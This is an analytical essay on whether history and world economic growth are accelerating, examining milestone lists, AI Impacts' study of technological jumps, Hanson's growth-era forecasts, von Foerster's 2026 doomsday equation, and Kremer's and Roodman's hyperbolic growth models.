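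Even when Panov and Modis include the same event, they can date it differently. Panov puts the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, between 590 and 510 million years ago. Modis combines it with the first land plants, trees, reptiles and insects, and dates them all to 430 million years ago.

Using different sources does not remove a bias that everyone shares. Modis and Panov both looked back from around 2000, and Schmidhuber says the historians behind Kurzweil's chart are all contemporary. Lists made in earlier centuries would be a better check. A list from 1800 should point roughly to the 2020s if history really is converging there, but to a date soon after 1800 if the pattern comes from memory.

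Population is stronger evidence than the milestones, since nobody chose which people to count based on how important they seemed. But population growth began to fall below von Foerster's curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev also thinks acceleration gives way to a long slowdown around 2029, rather than to a burst of progress.

### Choosing the events and choosing the rule

Whether researchers find acceleration can depend on which events they include. Chaline, Nottale and Grou (1999), in *L'arbre de la vie a-t-il une structure fractale ?*, looked for acceleration in the dates when dinosaur families appeared. They found none when they used every family in one standard catalogue. They then took five major branchings among the long-necked sauropods, about 230, 200, 180, 165 and 157 million years ago. The gaps between these dates shrink from 30 to 20, 15 and 8 million years, and the dates converge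 towards a limit about 139 million years ago.

Chaline and colleagues made the narrower choice because the full catalogue mixes large and small branches of the family tree, while the five dates come from a tree that other researchers had built from anatomical evidence. Since any dates look orderly once sorted, they also compared their fit with the fits they got from random sorted dates, and fewer than 2 in 1,000 were as good. This check accounts for luck in the dates but not for the researchers' freedom to choose the events, which they name as the main difficulty of the study. The limit also moved by 17 million years when they used slightly different dates for the same five branchings.

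The same formula fits some unlikely subjects. Brissaud (2007), in *La chronologie du jazz suit-elle une loi log-périodique ?*, applied it to jazz styles, which appeared faster and faster until about 1952 and then more slowly. Brissaud (2009) applied it to the discovery of the chemical elements and got a limit of 2055, give or take 25 years. Brissaud sees such results as signs of a general regularity in the timing of history. A simpler explanation is that a formula with two adjustable numbers will fit many short lists whose entries get closer together.

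The obvious remedy is to set the selection criteria before looking at the dates. Aunger (2007), in *A rigorous periodization of ‘big’ history*, accuses earlier authors of first requiring the events to fall on a line and then choosing events that did. In a related paper, *Major transitions in ‘big’ history*, Aunger (2007) compares the lists of 14 authors, who together name more than 100 events. No event appears on all 14 lists, and the most widely shared, the first life, appears on nine. Part of the disagreement is about scope, since some of these authors wrote only about biology or only about human societies.

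Aunger accepted an event only if a new source of energy led to a new form of organisation and a new way of controlling it. This left 16 transitions, from the first atoms to nuclear power. On Earth, the gap before a transition still shrank, from about a billion years for complex cells to 20,000 years for farming and 20 years for nuclear power. In the universe before life, the gaps grew longer. The transitions themselves stopped getting shorter about a hundred years ago, at 25 to 30 years each, so Aunger considers an infinite rate of change implausible.

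This rule reduces the influence of hindsight but does not eliminate it. Steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and nuclear power count as four transitions within about 200 years. A historian writing 10,000 years from now might well treat them as one, and both the recent acceleration and the plateau would then disappear from the list. The older acceleration would remain, because it seems unlikely that the first billion years of microbial life contained as many comparable changes as the last 10,000 years and that all evidence of them has been lost. So the milestone lists give some support to the claim that change has sped up, but almost none to a particular formula or date.

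### Sudden progress in technology

Technology is easier to study because numerical records exist for many inventions. To find out how often a technology jumps ahead of its past trend, AI Impacts gathered likely cases from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, for which it offered a bounty. For each case, the researchers chose one or more metrics, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then extended the earlier trend to each new data point, assuming that the metric grew by either a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. They measured the size of a jump by the number of years skipped, as in the earlier example.

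*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, or 38 by the count in the main write-up. Ten events put a trend more than 100 years ahead of the best guess from its past, and clearly outside any plausible continuation of it. AI Impacts calls these jumps large and robust. Another five events caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 put a trend at least 10 years ahead of the best guess, and often at least 100, but the earlier record was too noisy, short or sparse for the jump to be remarkable.

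| Large robust jump | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
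| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

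Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. Such jumps made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend and occurred about once per trend per thousand years.

### The size of a jump depends on the metric

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Reaching that level would have taken roughly another 5,600 years if explosives had kept improving by the same percentage each year, or about three million years if they had kept gaining the same amount each year. AI Impacts, using fuller data, puts the figure at 7,000 years. The jump is huge by any of these estimates, though not, as noted earlier, in energy per dollar.

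Grace lists several possible reasons why nuclear weapons were such a sudden advance. Fission was a new source of energy that released far more energy per unit of weight than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so developers could not start with a small bomb and gradually build larger ones. By the time scientists realised that such a weapon was possible, it was already well worth a huge effort, and the United States then spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

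The transatlantic flight of 1919 was a different sort of jump, in which years of gradual progress entered the record all at once. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the average speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If that aircraft could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of ships. But a non-stop crossing needs a range of about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of gains in speed didn't appear in the Atlantic record until aircraft could fly that far. In the record for airspeed itself, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years until 1956.

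A threshold of this kind can make a jump predictable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts out many times faster than 1950s aircraft. Grace thinks that anyone following rocket progress could plausibly have foreseen a leap in the speed of weapons across the ocean. Past Atlantic crossing speeds alone would have given no warning of it.

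Whether the *Great Eastern* looks sudden depends on how one draws the earlier trend. This steamship weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. If one assumes that ship size grew by a steady amount or a steady percentage, the *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early. But the warships had grown at an increasing rate, close to a hyperbola. If one extends that curve, the ship came only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size, and the smaller jumps in the warship record disappear.

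The ship may still have been remarkable. The hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, so measured against it, no ship of that time could have been much more than 13 years early, whatever its size. The curve also failed as a forecast, since on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A curve chosen after seeing the whole record can make an event look unsurprising even if it would not have helped a forecaster at the time.

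Small changes in the definition of a record can matter just as much. Compared with the tallest structures ever built, the Eiffel Tower came about 10,000 years early, because nobody in the previous four thousand years had built anything more than 20% taller than the tallest pyramid. If the record includes only structures that are still standing, the tower came 54 years early.

The trends with the most jumps measured features of products, such as the size of a ship, rather than how well a whole activity was going. Grace counts an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, large or small, in the 16 trends of this kind, and 0.7 in the other 22. A single determined builder can push one feature to an extreme if nobody minds the cost. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, built to frighten Parisians, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the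 previous known record was about one mile, but the shells were small and only accurate enough to hit a city.

Some celebrated inventions barely show up as sudden changes in the data. AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, partly because an effective but much nastier treatment already existed. The printing press produced no clear jump in the number of books, but afterwards that number doubled every 43 years instead of every 104.

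For studying transitions, this change of pace matters more than the jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump, though Grace describes this link as a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until the 1987 discovery, and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The burst of pyramid building, by contrast, was over within about a century, and nobody beat its record for nearly four thousand years. It was an extremal event in the history of building, whereas the new superconductors were a small transition within their field.

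### Why the result is only a loose upper bound

AI Impacts chose its trends because someone thought they might contain a jump. An ordinary trend probably contains fewer jumps, so AI Impacts treats its rate as an upper bound. The bound is loose because nobody knows how much this selection raised the rate, and because other errors lower it. For example, some records cover only a short period and may leave out earlier jumps.

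The count also depends on how finely the researchers divide a subject. Four of the ten large events come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. Adding similar measures for the Pacific would probably have raised the number of trends with jumps without teaching us much more about technology.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, instead took 50 technologies, from candle making to radar, from Wikipedia's coverage of the history of technology, which wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged each one mainly by reading its article, and found a jump in 19, a possible jump in 13 and probably none in 18. He rated 12 of the actual or possible jumps as big, which is 24% of the sample. He then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, giving 4 in 50, or 8%.

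Sempere's yearly rate was about 1%, compared with AI Impacts' 0.1%, mostly because of the starting date he chose. He left out printing and timed the other 11 big jumps from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that came later. The average wait before a jump was 88 years. When he instead timed them from the first mention of each technology, which for some was thousands of years ago, the average wait was 1,055 years and the rate fell to 0.1%.

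Critics questioned many of Sempere's cases. He had listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor that later made integrated circuits possible, as a possible big jump. But at first it was slower and less reliable than its rival, and the computing a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after its invention in 1959. Critics also questioned petroleum. Its use took off after about 1850, but use can rise very quickly whenever a slightly better product displaces a worse one. The rise would reflect a jump in performance, and not just in adoption, only if people had suddenly become much better at heating their homes or travelling long distances.

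A researcher from AI Impacts added that a broad heading such as robotics covers many separate technologies, so it may well contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Eight of Sempere's subjects were also in the AI Impacts study, which had confirmed a jump in three of them. That is close to Sempere's guess of one in three, though eight cases are too few to show whether his guess is right.

One critic made the opposite complaint, that enough archival work can make almost any development look continuous, because a few specialists were always watching some number rise. The critic argued that what matters is whether the development surprised the people it affected. European ships may have grown gradually, but the Aztecs did not experience them that way. This is a fair point about consequences, but it does not help much in estimating how often sudden change happens, since nearly any invention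 will surprise someone who has not been following it.

### What a fair sample would need

To get a fair sample, researchers would pick trends before knowing their shape, for example by taking every tenth series in a handbook of historical statistics. They would also choose the metric and the rule for extending the earlier trend in advance. Otherwise, they could choose a method that puts the ship *Great Eastern* either 400 years or 11 years ahead of the trend.

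They would also have to count the years in which a technology could have jumped and did not. Sempere's 1% a year comes only from technologies that did jump, with 11 jumps after a combined 969 years. His sample had 38 others with no big jump. If each of those had existed for 150 years since 1750, they would add 5,700 years without a jump, and the rate would fall to 11 in 6,669, or about 0.16% a year. Sempere makes a similar correction and arrives at about 0.1%. At that rate, a given technology has about a 1% chance of a big jump in any particular decade, even though a fair share of technologies jump at some point.

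Nobody can draw a fair sample of great transitions, because Earth is the only planet whose history we know, and we could only have arisen on a planet where intelligent life evolved. The nearest substitute is a quantity such as population or world output, which historians can estimate for uneventful centuries as well as eventful ones. Such a record doesn't gain an extra burst of growth because people remember recent events vividly. But the figures for the distant past are rough, and researchers still have to decide where one era ends and the next begins.

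## Do past growth eras predict a faster one?

World output is the fullest record of this kind. Hanson used it to forecast that, if past growth eras are a guide, the world economy could enter a new era within a century and then double every few weeks.

### Two million years of output

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson began with a series that the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) had built largely from population estimates. Until about 1800, most people lived near subsistence, so total output roughly followed population. Hanson therefore measures output in units of one person's subsistence income, so an economy of size 4 million could just support 4 million people.

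Hanson replaced DeLong's figures for the time before 10,000 BC with newer estimates, partly based on genetics. These put about 10,000 people on Earth in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The series has 54 points, but these two cover more than 99% of the time it spans.

Later figures are also rough. Those for the farming era come largely from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* quotes them as saying that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For the period since 1800, DeLong multiplied the growth in output per person by an extra factor of four, because about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. DeLong admits he chose this factor "somewhat arbitrarily". The factor adds two doublings to the industrial era.

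### Fitting the eras

Hanson's simpler model adds several quantities, each growing at its own steady rate, like the two regions in the earlier example. Hanson needed four quantities, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first two correspond to hunting and farming, and the last to industry. The 58-year phase matches no familiar era and seems to be there only because growth sped up more gradually than a simple sum allows.

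To do without it, Hanson combined three quantities using a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the old economy, *y* is the new one, and *a* determines how abruptly one replaces the other. When *a* is 1, output is the sum of *x* and *y*. When *a* is large, output is close to the larger of the two, so growth switches suddenly from one rate to the other. When *a* is close to zero, the change takes a very long time. At any moment, the growth rate is an average of the old and new rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*.

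In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the start of farming, which indicates a sharp change, and 0.094 for the start of industry, which indicates a very gradual one. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming.

| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous era | Growth during the era |
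|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown | 16 doublings (65,000-fold), in brain size |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 doublings (480-fold) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 doublings (190-fold) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | At least 9.2 doublings (590-fold) by 2000 |

The last row looks odd because the industrial revolution began long before 2020 and world output has never doubled every 6.3 years. In this model, the industrial transition is so slow that it was only about half complete in 2000. Growth was still a blend of the old and new rates, so output was doubling about every 15 years.

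### From ratios to a forecast

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as the previous ones. The economy doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 246 gives a next doubling time of nine days, and dividing by 144 gives 16 days. An economy that doubled every 16 days would double about 23 times in a year, which would make it several million times larger.

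Animal brains provide a third ratio. In the fossil record, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. The human population grew 152 times as fast during the hunting era, and the same speed-up today would give a doubling time of 15 days. This is close to the other two results, but it compares brain size with population, so the agreement may mean little.

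The choice of model matters much more than whether brains are included. The simple sum fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% versus 1.7%, but it gives a far wider range of answers.

| Model | Speed-up repeated | Factor | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three eras, gradual switch | Hunting to farming | 246 | 9 days |
| Three eras, gradual switch | Brains to hunting | 152 | 15 days |
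| Three eras, gradual switch | Farming to industry | 144 | 16 days |
| Simple sum | Hunting to farming | 267 | 3 weeks |
| Simple sum | Brains to hunting | 148 | 5 weeks |
| Simple sum | Farming to the 58-year phase | 15 | 1 year |
| Simple sum | The 58-year phase to industry | 4 | 4 years |

An error in the ancient population figures would also change the answer. Suppose the population took 200,000 years, instead of 2 million, to grow from 10,000 foragers to the 4 million people alive when farming began. The forager population would then have doubled every 23,000 years, and growth under farming would have been only 25 times as fast. If the next era sped up growth by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to three months.

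Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum starts from the observed doubling time of 15 years, takes speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and forecasts a doubling time of "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. Starting from 6 years would give roughly the published range.

Hanson estimated when the next era might begin by assuming that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings of output. The estimated date varies greatly depending on whether one counts doublings of total output or only of the part attributed to that era.

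| Model and method of counting | If industry lasts as long as a past economic era | If it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Three eras, total output | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Three eras, industrial part only | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |
| Simple sum, total output | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |

Three of these dates had passed before Hanson wrote the paper. In 2008 Hanson counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, and concluded that the world seemed "already overdue" for another transition. Two of the ten come from DeLong's adjustment for new kinds of goods. Without them, the count for industry is eight, which is within the range of the other two eras, so another transition would not be overdue.

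### How firmly Hanson held the forecast

Hanson softened the claim in later versions of the paper. In May 2000 he wrote that if one accepts the model and its assumptions, it is "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change will probably come within a century. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one. In 2008 the printed article opened with the statement that Hanson expected a change more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions. He called this too bold and explained that the last draft had said such a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

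Hanson stated his confidence most clearly later that year, in a debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he gave a probability of 1/4 to 1/2 that the series would not continue roughly as it had. That leaves at least an even chance that it would, a strong claim to base on so few eras.

Hanson's dates have moved both earlier and later. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson put a switch to much faster growth roughly a century and a half away, later than most of the dates in the 2000 paper. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he described large increases in the rate of innovation as extremely rare in history, but did not find it implausible that one might come in the near future. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought human-level AI was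 probably at least a century away. The 2008 article had named machine intelligence as the most likely cause of the next era. Together, these two views put the transition well after 2075, unless something else causes it.

### How much warning would there be?

In 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil used Hanson's eras to estimate how early anyone could have seen a transition coming, and arrived at less than half the time the economy was then taking to double. The farming and industrial transitions both fit within that limit, as the earlier comparison showed. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so the next transition might give less than ten years' warning. Erdil concluded that seeing no sign of a transition today should not change anyone's estimate of how likely one is in the coming century.

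If signs of a transition would appear only shortly before it, their absence today lowers its probability only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives a transition a 10% chance over the next century, spread evenly, and expects to see signs ten years ahead. Seeing none rules out only the first decade, so the chance falls to about 9%. If the forecaster expected signs 50 years ahead, it would fall to about 5%.

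Hanson's own illustration allows even less warning. It assumes a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a switch as gradual, in the model's terms, as the industrial one. If the effect first became noticeable in 2041, the growth rate that year would be 6% higher than before, for example 3.18% instead of 3%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

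But Erdil's argument assumes that transitions speed up along with the economy. Measured in years, there was plenty of warning before the industrial transition. By one estimate, British output grew by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, doubling about every 116 years, compared with 900 for a typical farming economy. Part of that growth was recovery from the Black Death. When a commenter cited the figures against the argument, Erdil conceded that they made the case for a sharp break less clear.

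People who watched the right small part of the economy could also have had early notice. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. World output did not start doubling every 15 years or so until the twentieth century. But in 1750 it would have been hard to know that journals were the thing to watch, because some part of the economy is nearly always growing much faster than the whole, and almost all such parts slow down once the size of the economy limits them.

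### Are the eras in the history or in the model?

Hanson's two models each have eight adjustable numbers. The simple sum has a size and a growth rate for each of its four quantities, while the other model has a size and a growth rate for each of three quantities, plus two values of *a*. Eight is a lot for 54 points, especially as neighbouring points tend to be similar, so a close fit is not surprising.

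A better test is to hide part of the data and see whether a model predicts it. Hanson refitted both models using only the figures up to 1900. The simple sum then forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-era model, which Hanson prefers, forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the dominance of industry to 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, going from 6.3 years to 6.4. Hanson concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

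The years since 2000 provide a second test. The three-era model implies growth of about 5.1% a year in 2000, 5.7% in 2020 and eventually 11.6%. The simple sum implies a steady 4.7%. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year, or about 4.4% with DeLong's adjustment for new goods continued at its average pace. The simple sum has come closer in both tests, and it is the model that allows the next doubling time to be as long as four years.

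A reader commenting on a blog post in which Hanson restated the model raised a more basic doubt, wondering whether the output estimates were themselves built by assuming exponential growth. The doubt is reasonable for the hunting era. The genetic study Hanson relied on only failed to reject steady exponential growth, and two early estimates cannot show whether growth was steady or came in bursts. The record is much better for the farming era, and the broad contrast between farming and industry does not depend on any model. Output took many centuries to double in the farming era, but came to double within decades under industry. Whether this change happened in a step or along a single accelerating curve, as Roodman models it, is a separate dispute.

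Growth within an era may not be exponential either. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage. A quantity that gains 2 a year grows by 2% when it is at 100 but by only 1% when it reaches 200. If total output grew this way, eras would have no fixed doubling times whose ratios could be extrapolated. But output also depends on population and investment, so the finding does not carry over directly. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth*, finds that the yearly gain itself changed size in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. That supports the idea of distinct growth phases, but it puts three breaks in a period where Hanson's preferred model has one.

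### Why should the ratios repeat?

Even if Hanson has the eras right, there are very few of them. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts, objects that people call just two transitions in human history "phase shifts" to convince themselves that a simple law lies behind them. Erdil replies that nobody can assume the present growth rate will continue, either. That is a fair answer to someone confident that it will, but it gives no reason to expect growth to speed up 144 or 246 times.

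Three ratios would be weak evidence about a fourth even if the same process produced all four. The fourth would be equally likely to rank first, second, third or last in size, so it would have only a one in two chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the earlier three. Hanson's "remarkably precise estimate" of about two weeks is precise only because the three past ratios happen to be similar in one of the two models.

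A much weaker version of the forecast survives this objection. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 23 years. A speed-up of only ten times would cut that to 2.3 years, or growth of about 35% a year, which is enough to count as explosive. Even the smallest ratio in the simple sum, about four, would bring growth to nearly 13% a year. Forecasters therefore do not need the ratios to repeat exactly, but they still need a reason to expect another transition.

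Yudkowsky asked why these transitions happen, why they have been similar, and whether the same causes are still at work. Without answers, he argued, nobody should be surprised if the pattern stops, just as house prices rose for a long time and then fell.

Hanson offered a partial explanation in 2000. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy may make more attempts to find one. Either mechanism would explain why transitions happen only after output has grown a great deal, but not why each new era should be more than a hundred times as fast as the last, as the forecast of days or weeks requires.

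Hanson also had a more direct argument that does not use the ratios. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that replaced human labour would affect the whole economy, unlike an innovation that improved only farming or transport. Factories could make these machines much faster than people can raise and educate new workers. In the 2000 paper, Hanson noted that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades. If hardware growth predicts the next era's growth rate, as the growth of scientific journals predicted industry's, the economy would come to double every one to two years, or grow 41% to 100% a year. That is far faster than anything in the record but far slower than doubling every two weeks.

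## Has growth been accelerating smoothly, and did it stop?

In Hanson's model, growth is steady within each era and jumps between eras. Other researchers think growth has sped up all along, because a larger population or economy grows faster than a smaller one. If they are right, the farming and industrial revolutions were bumps on a single curve, and forecasters do not have to guess when the next era will start. But such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date, and the best-known estimate of that date was 13 November 2026.

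### How growth reaches infinity in a finite time

In the general rule given earlier, an economy of size *y* grows at the rate *sy*^*B*, so d*y*/d*t* = *sy*^(1+*B*). The quantity 1/*y*^*B* shrinks as the economy grows. Its rate of change is

−*B* × *y*^(−*B*−1) × d*y*/d*t* = −*sB*

so it falls by the same amount, *sB*, every year. If *B* is above zero, it must eventually reach zero, and 1/*y*^*B* is zero only when *y* is infinite. It starts at 1/*y*₀^*B*, where *y*₀ is today's size, so it gets there after 1/(*sBy*₀^*B*) years. Since *sy*₀^*B* is today's growth rate, this simplifies to

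years until infinity = 1 / (*B* × today's growth rate)

The table applies this to an economy that is growing at 3% a year.

| *B* | Growth rate once the economy has doubled | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5% | Never |
| 0 | 3% | Never |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 333 |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 61 |
| 1 | 6% | 33 |

When *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles. When *B* is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates more slowly, but the economy still reaches infinity, only later. Even with a *B* of 0.1, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in any historical record, it does so within a few centuries.

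### The date that passed

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot suggested that people might be different, because they can communicate and work together against natural hazards. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards and fitted the formula

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

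This corresponds to a *B* of about 1.01. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

Von Foerster's paper predicted a date of 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the catastrophe and thought society would find a way to keep population within bounds.

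The next table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For 2026 the United Nations projected about 8.3 billion people and growth of a little over 0.8% a year.

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the world population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but total population did not fall below the formula's curve until the mid-1990s. The formula required growth to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth fell behind during the 1970s, but the total stayed above the curve for longer because it had been about 10% ahead. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, dates the loss of accuracy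 to around 1993. In 1990 the forecast was still only 6% out, even though growth had stopped accelerating some twenty years before.

A falling birth rate proved von Foerster and his colleagues wrong. They had written that to hold population constant, people would have to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family. The birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

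### Why more people might mean faster growth

The standard explanation for the curve, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per person is back at subsistence. Better technology therefore supports a larger population at the same standard of living. The second is that every person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful. An idea helps everyone, however many people there are, because one farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop anyone else from using it.

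Under the second assumption, the growth rate of the technology level, *A*, is proportional to the population, *L*. Under the first, *L* rises in step with *A*, so the growth rate of *L* is also proportional to *L*, as in the formula with *B* equal to 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years, by checking whether growth between successive estimates rose with population. Using the figures up to 1960, Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on a time series. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. By 1500 the largest of these regions had the most advanced technology and the smallest had the simplest, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. But with so few regions, many other differences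 could explain the ranking.

### Adding chance to the curve

Neither of these curves dealt properly with chance. If a plague kills a third of the population, the survivors start the next century with fewer people, so in this model they also grow more slowly, and the setback lasts. Roodman allowed for this with mathematics that financial economists use for share prices, in which a random shock arrives at every moment and affects everything that follows. Informally, the model is

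growth rate = *sy*^*B* + *δ* + random shock

where *δ* is a constant, usually negative, for the knowledge and equipment that people lose over time. He completed the paper in June 2020, though he posted it to a preprint server only in May 2026.

Roodman's preferred version uses gross world product since 10,000 BC, with one figure per decade after 1950. It gives a *B* of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy has raised its growth rate by about 46%. Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, and the chance that it never does is about 10^−69 in the model.

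The date depends on which figures go into the model.

| Version of the model | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Preferred version | 2047 |
| Ancient figures lowered by their margin of error | 2050 |
| Ancient figures raised by their margin of error | 2043 |
| From 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, one figure per year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
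| DeLong's series, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population instead of output | 2175 |

The predicted date of the growth explosion depends more on the recent figures than on the ancient ones, where errors make little difference. With data up to 2000, the median predicted year was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data pushed it back sixteen years, to 2047.

The formula for the years until infinity suggests why. The preferred estimate put infinity 28 years away in 2019. With *B* at 0.55, that implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, leaving random shocks aside, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%. The model's expected growth rate depends only on the size of the economy, not on how slowly an economy of that size has been growing. Putting the actual rate into the formula moves infinity to about 2069.

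Roodman also looked at where the model fits badly. When he fitted it only to figures up to 1700, it implied about a one in ten chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. One such miss would mean little, but output was also higher than expected in 1870 and 1913. Since 1960 it has been lower than expected, by a wider margin each decade. Random shocks should not produce long runs of errors in the same direction, so the runs suggest that a single curve misses changes that happened around 1800 and again around 1960.

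### What a chance of 10^−69 measures

In this model, an economy avoids infinite output only if bad luck shrinks it so far that losses outweigh growth and it dwindles towards nothing. For a world economy of $74 trillion, the chance of this is 10^−69. The model does not allow for growth of 2% or 3% a year for ever, which most economists would consider the natural alternative.

The chance of avoiding infinity fell by a factor of more than 10^69, to 5 × 10^−139, when Roodman started in 1 million BC and used yearly figures after 1950. The two versions also give different odds that growth would ever take off. In the longer one, early humans had only a 2% chance, and one of 99 simulated histories took off. In the version that begins in 10,000 BC, takeoff was practically certain from the start.

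The model's 10^−69 chance of no explosion is useful only to someone who is equally sure of the model. If a forecaster is 99% sure that the model is right, and thinks explosive growth has a 50% chance if it is wrong, they should give no explosion a 0.5% chance. Almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt about the model. The model's runs of errors warrant more doubt than 1%, so a forecaster who accounted for them would give no explosion a far higher chance.

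Roodman does not take the infinity literally. He notes that the model omits things that would matter near the explosion, including natural resources and people's ability to change their behaviour when they see it coming. In one simulation he let production use up natural resources, and output fell to zero just as it was about to explode. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests, and could either speed up greatly or collapse.

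### How much of the ancient record is guesswork?

Garfinkel spent a long time checking the figures behind these curves, and concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that they offer very little support for steady acceleration before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He thinks a single phase change explains faster industrial growth at least as well as steady acceleration since the beginning of farming.

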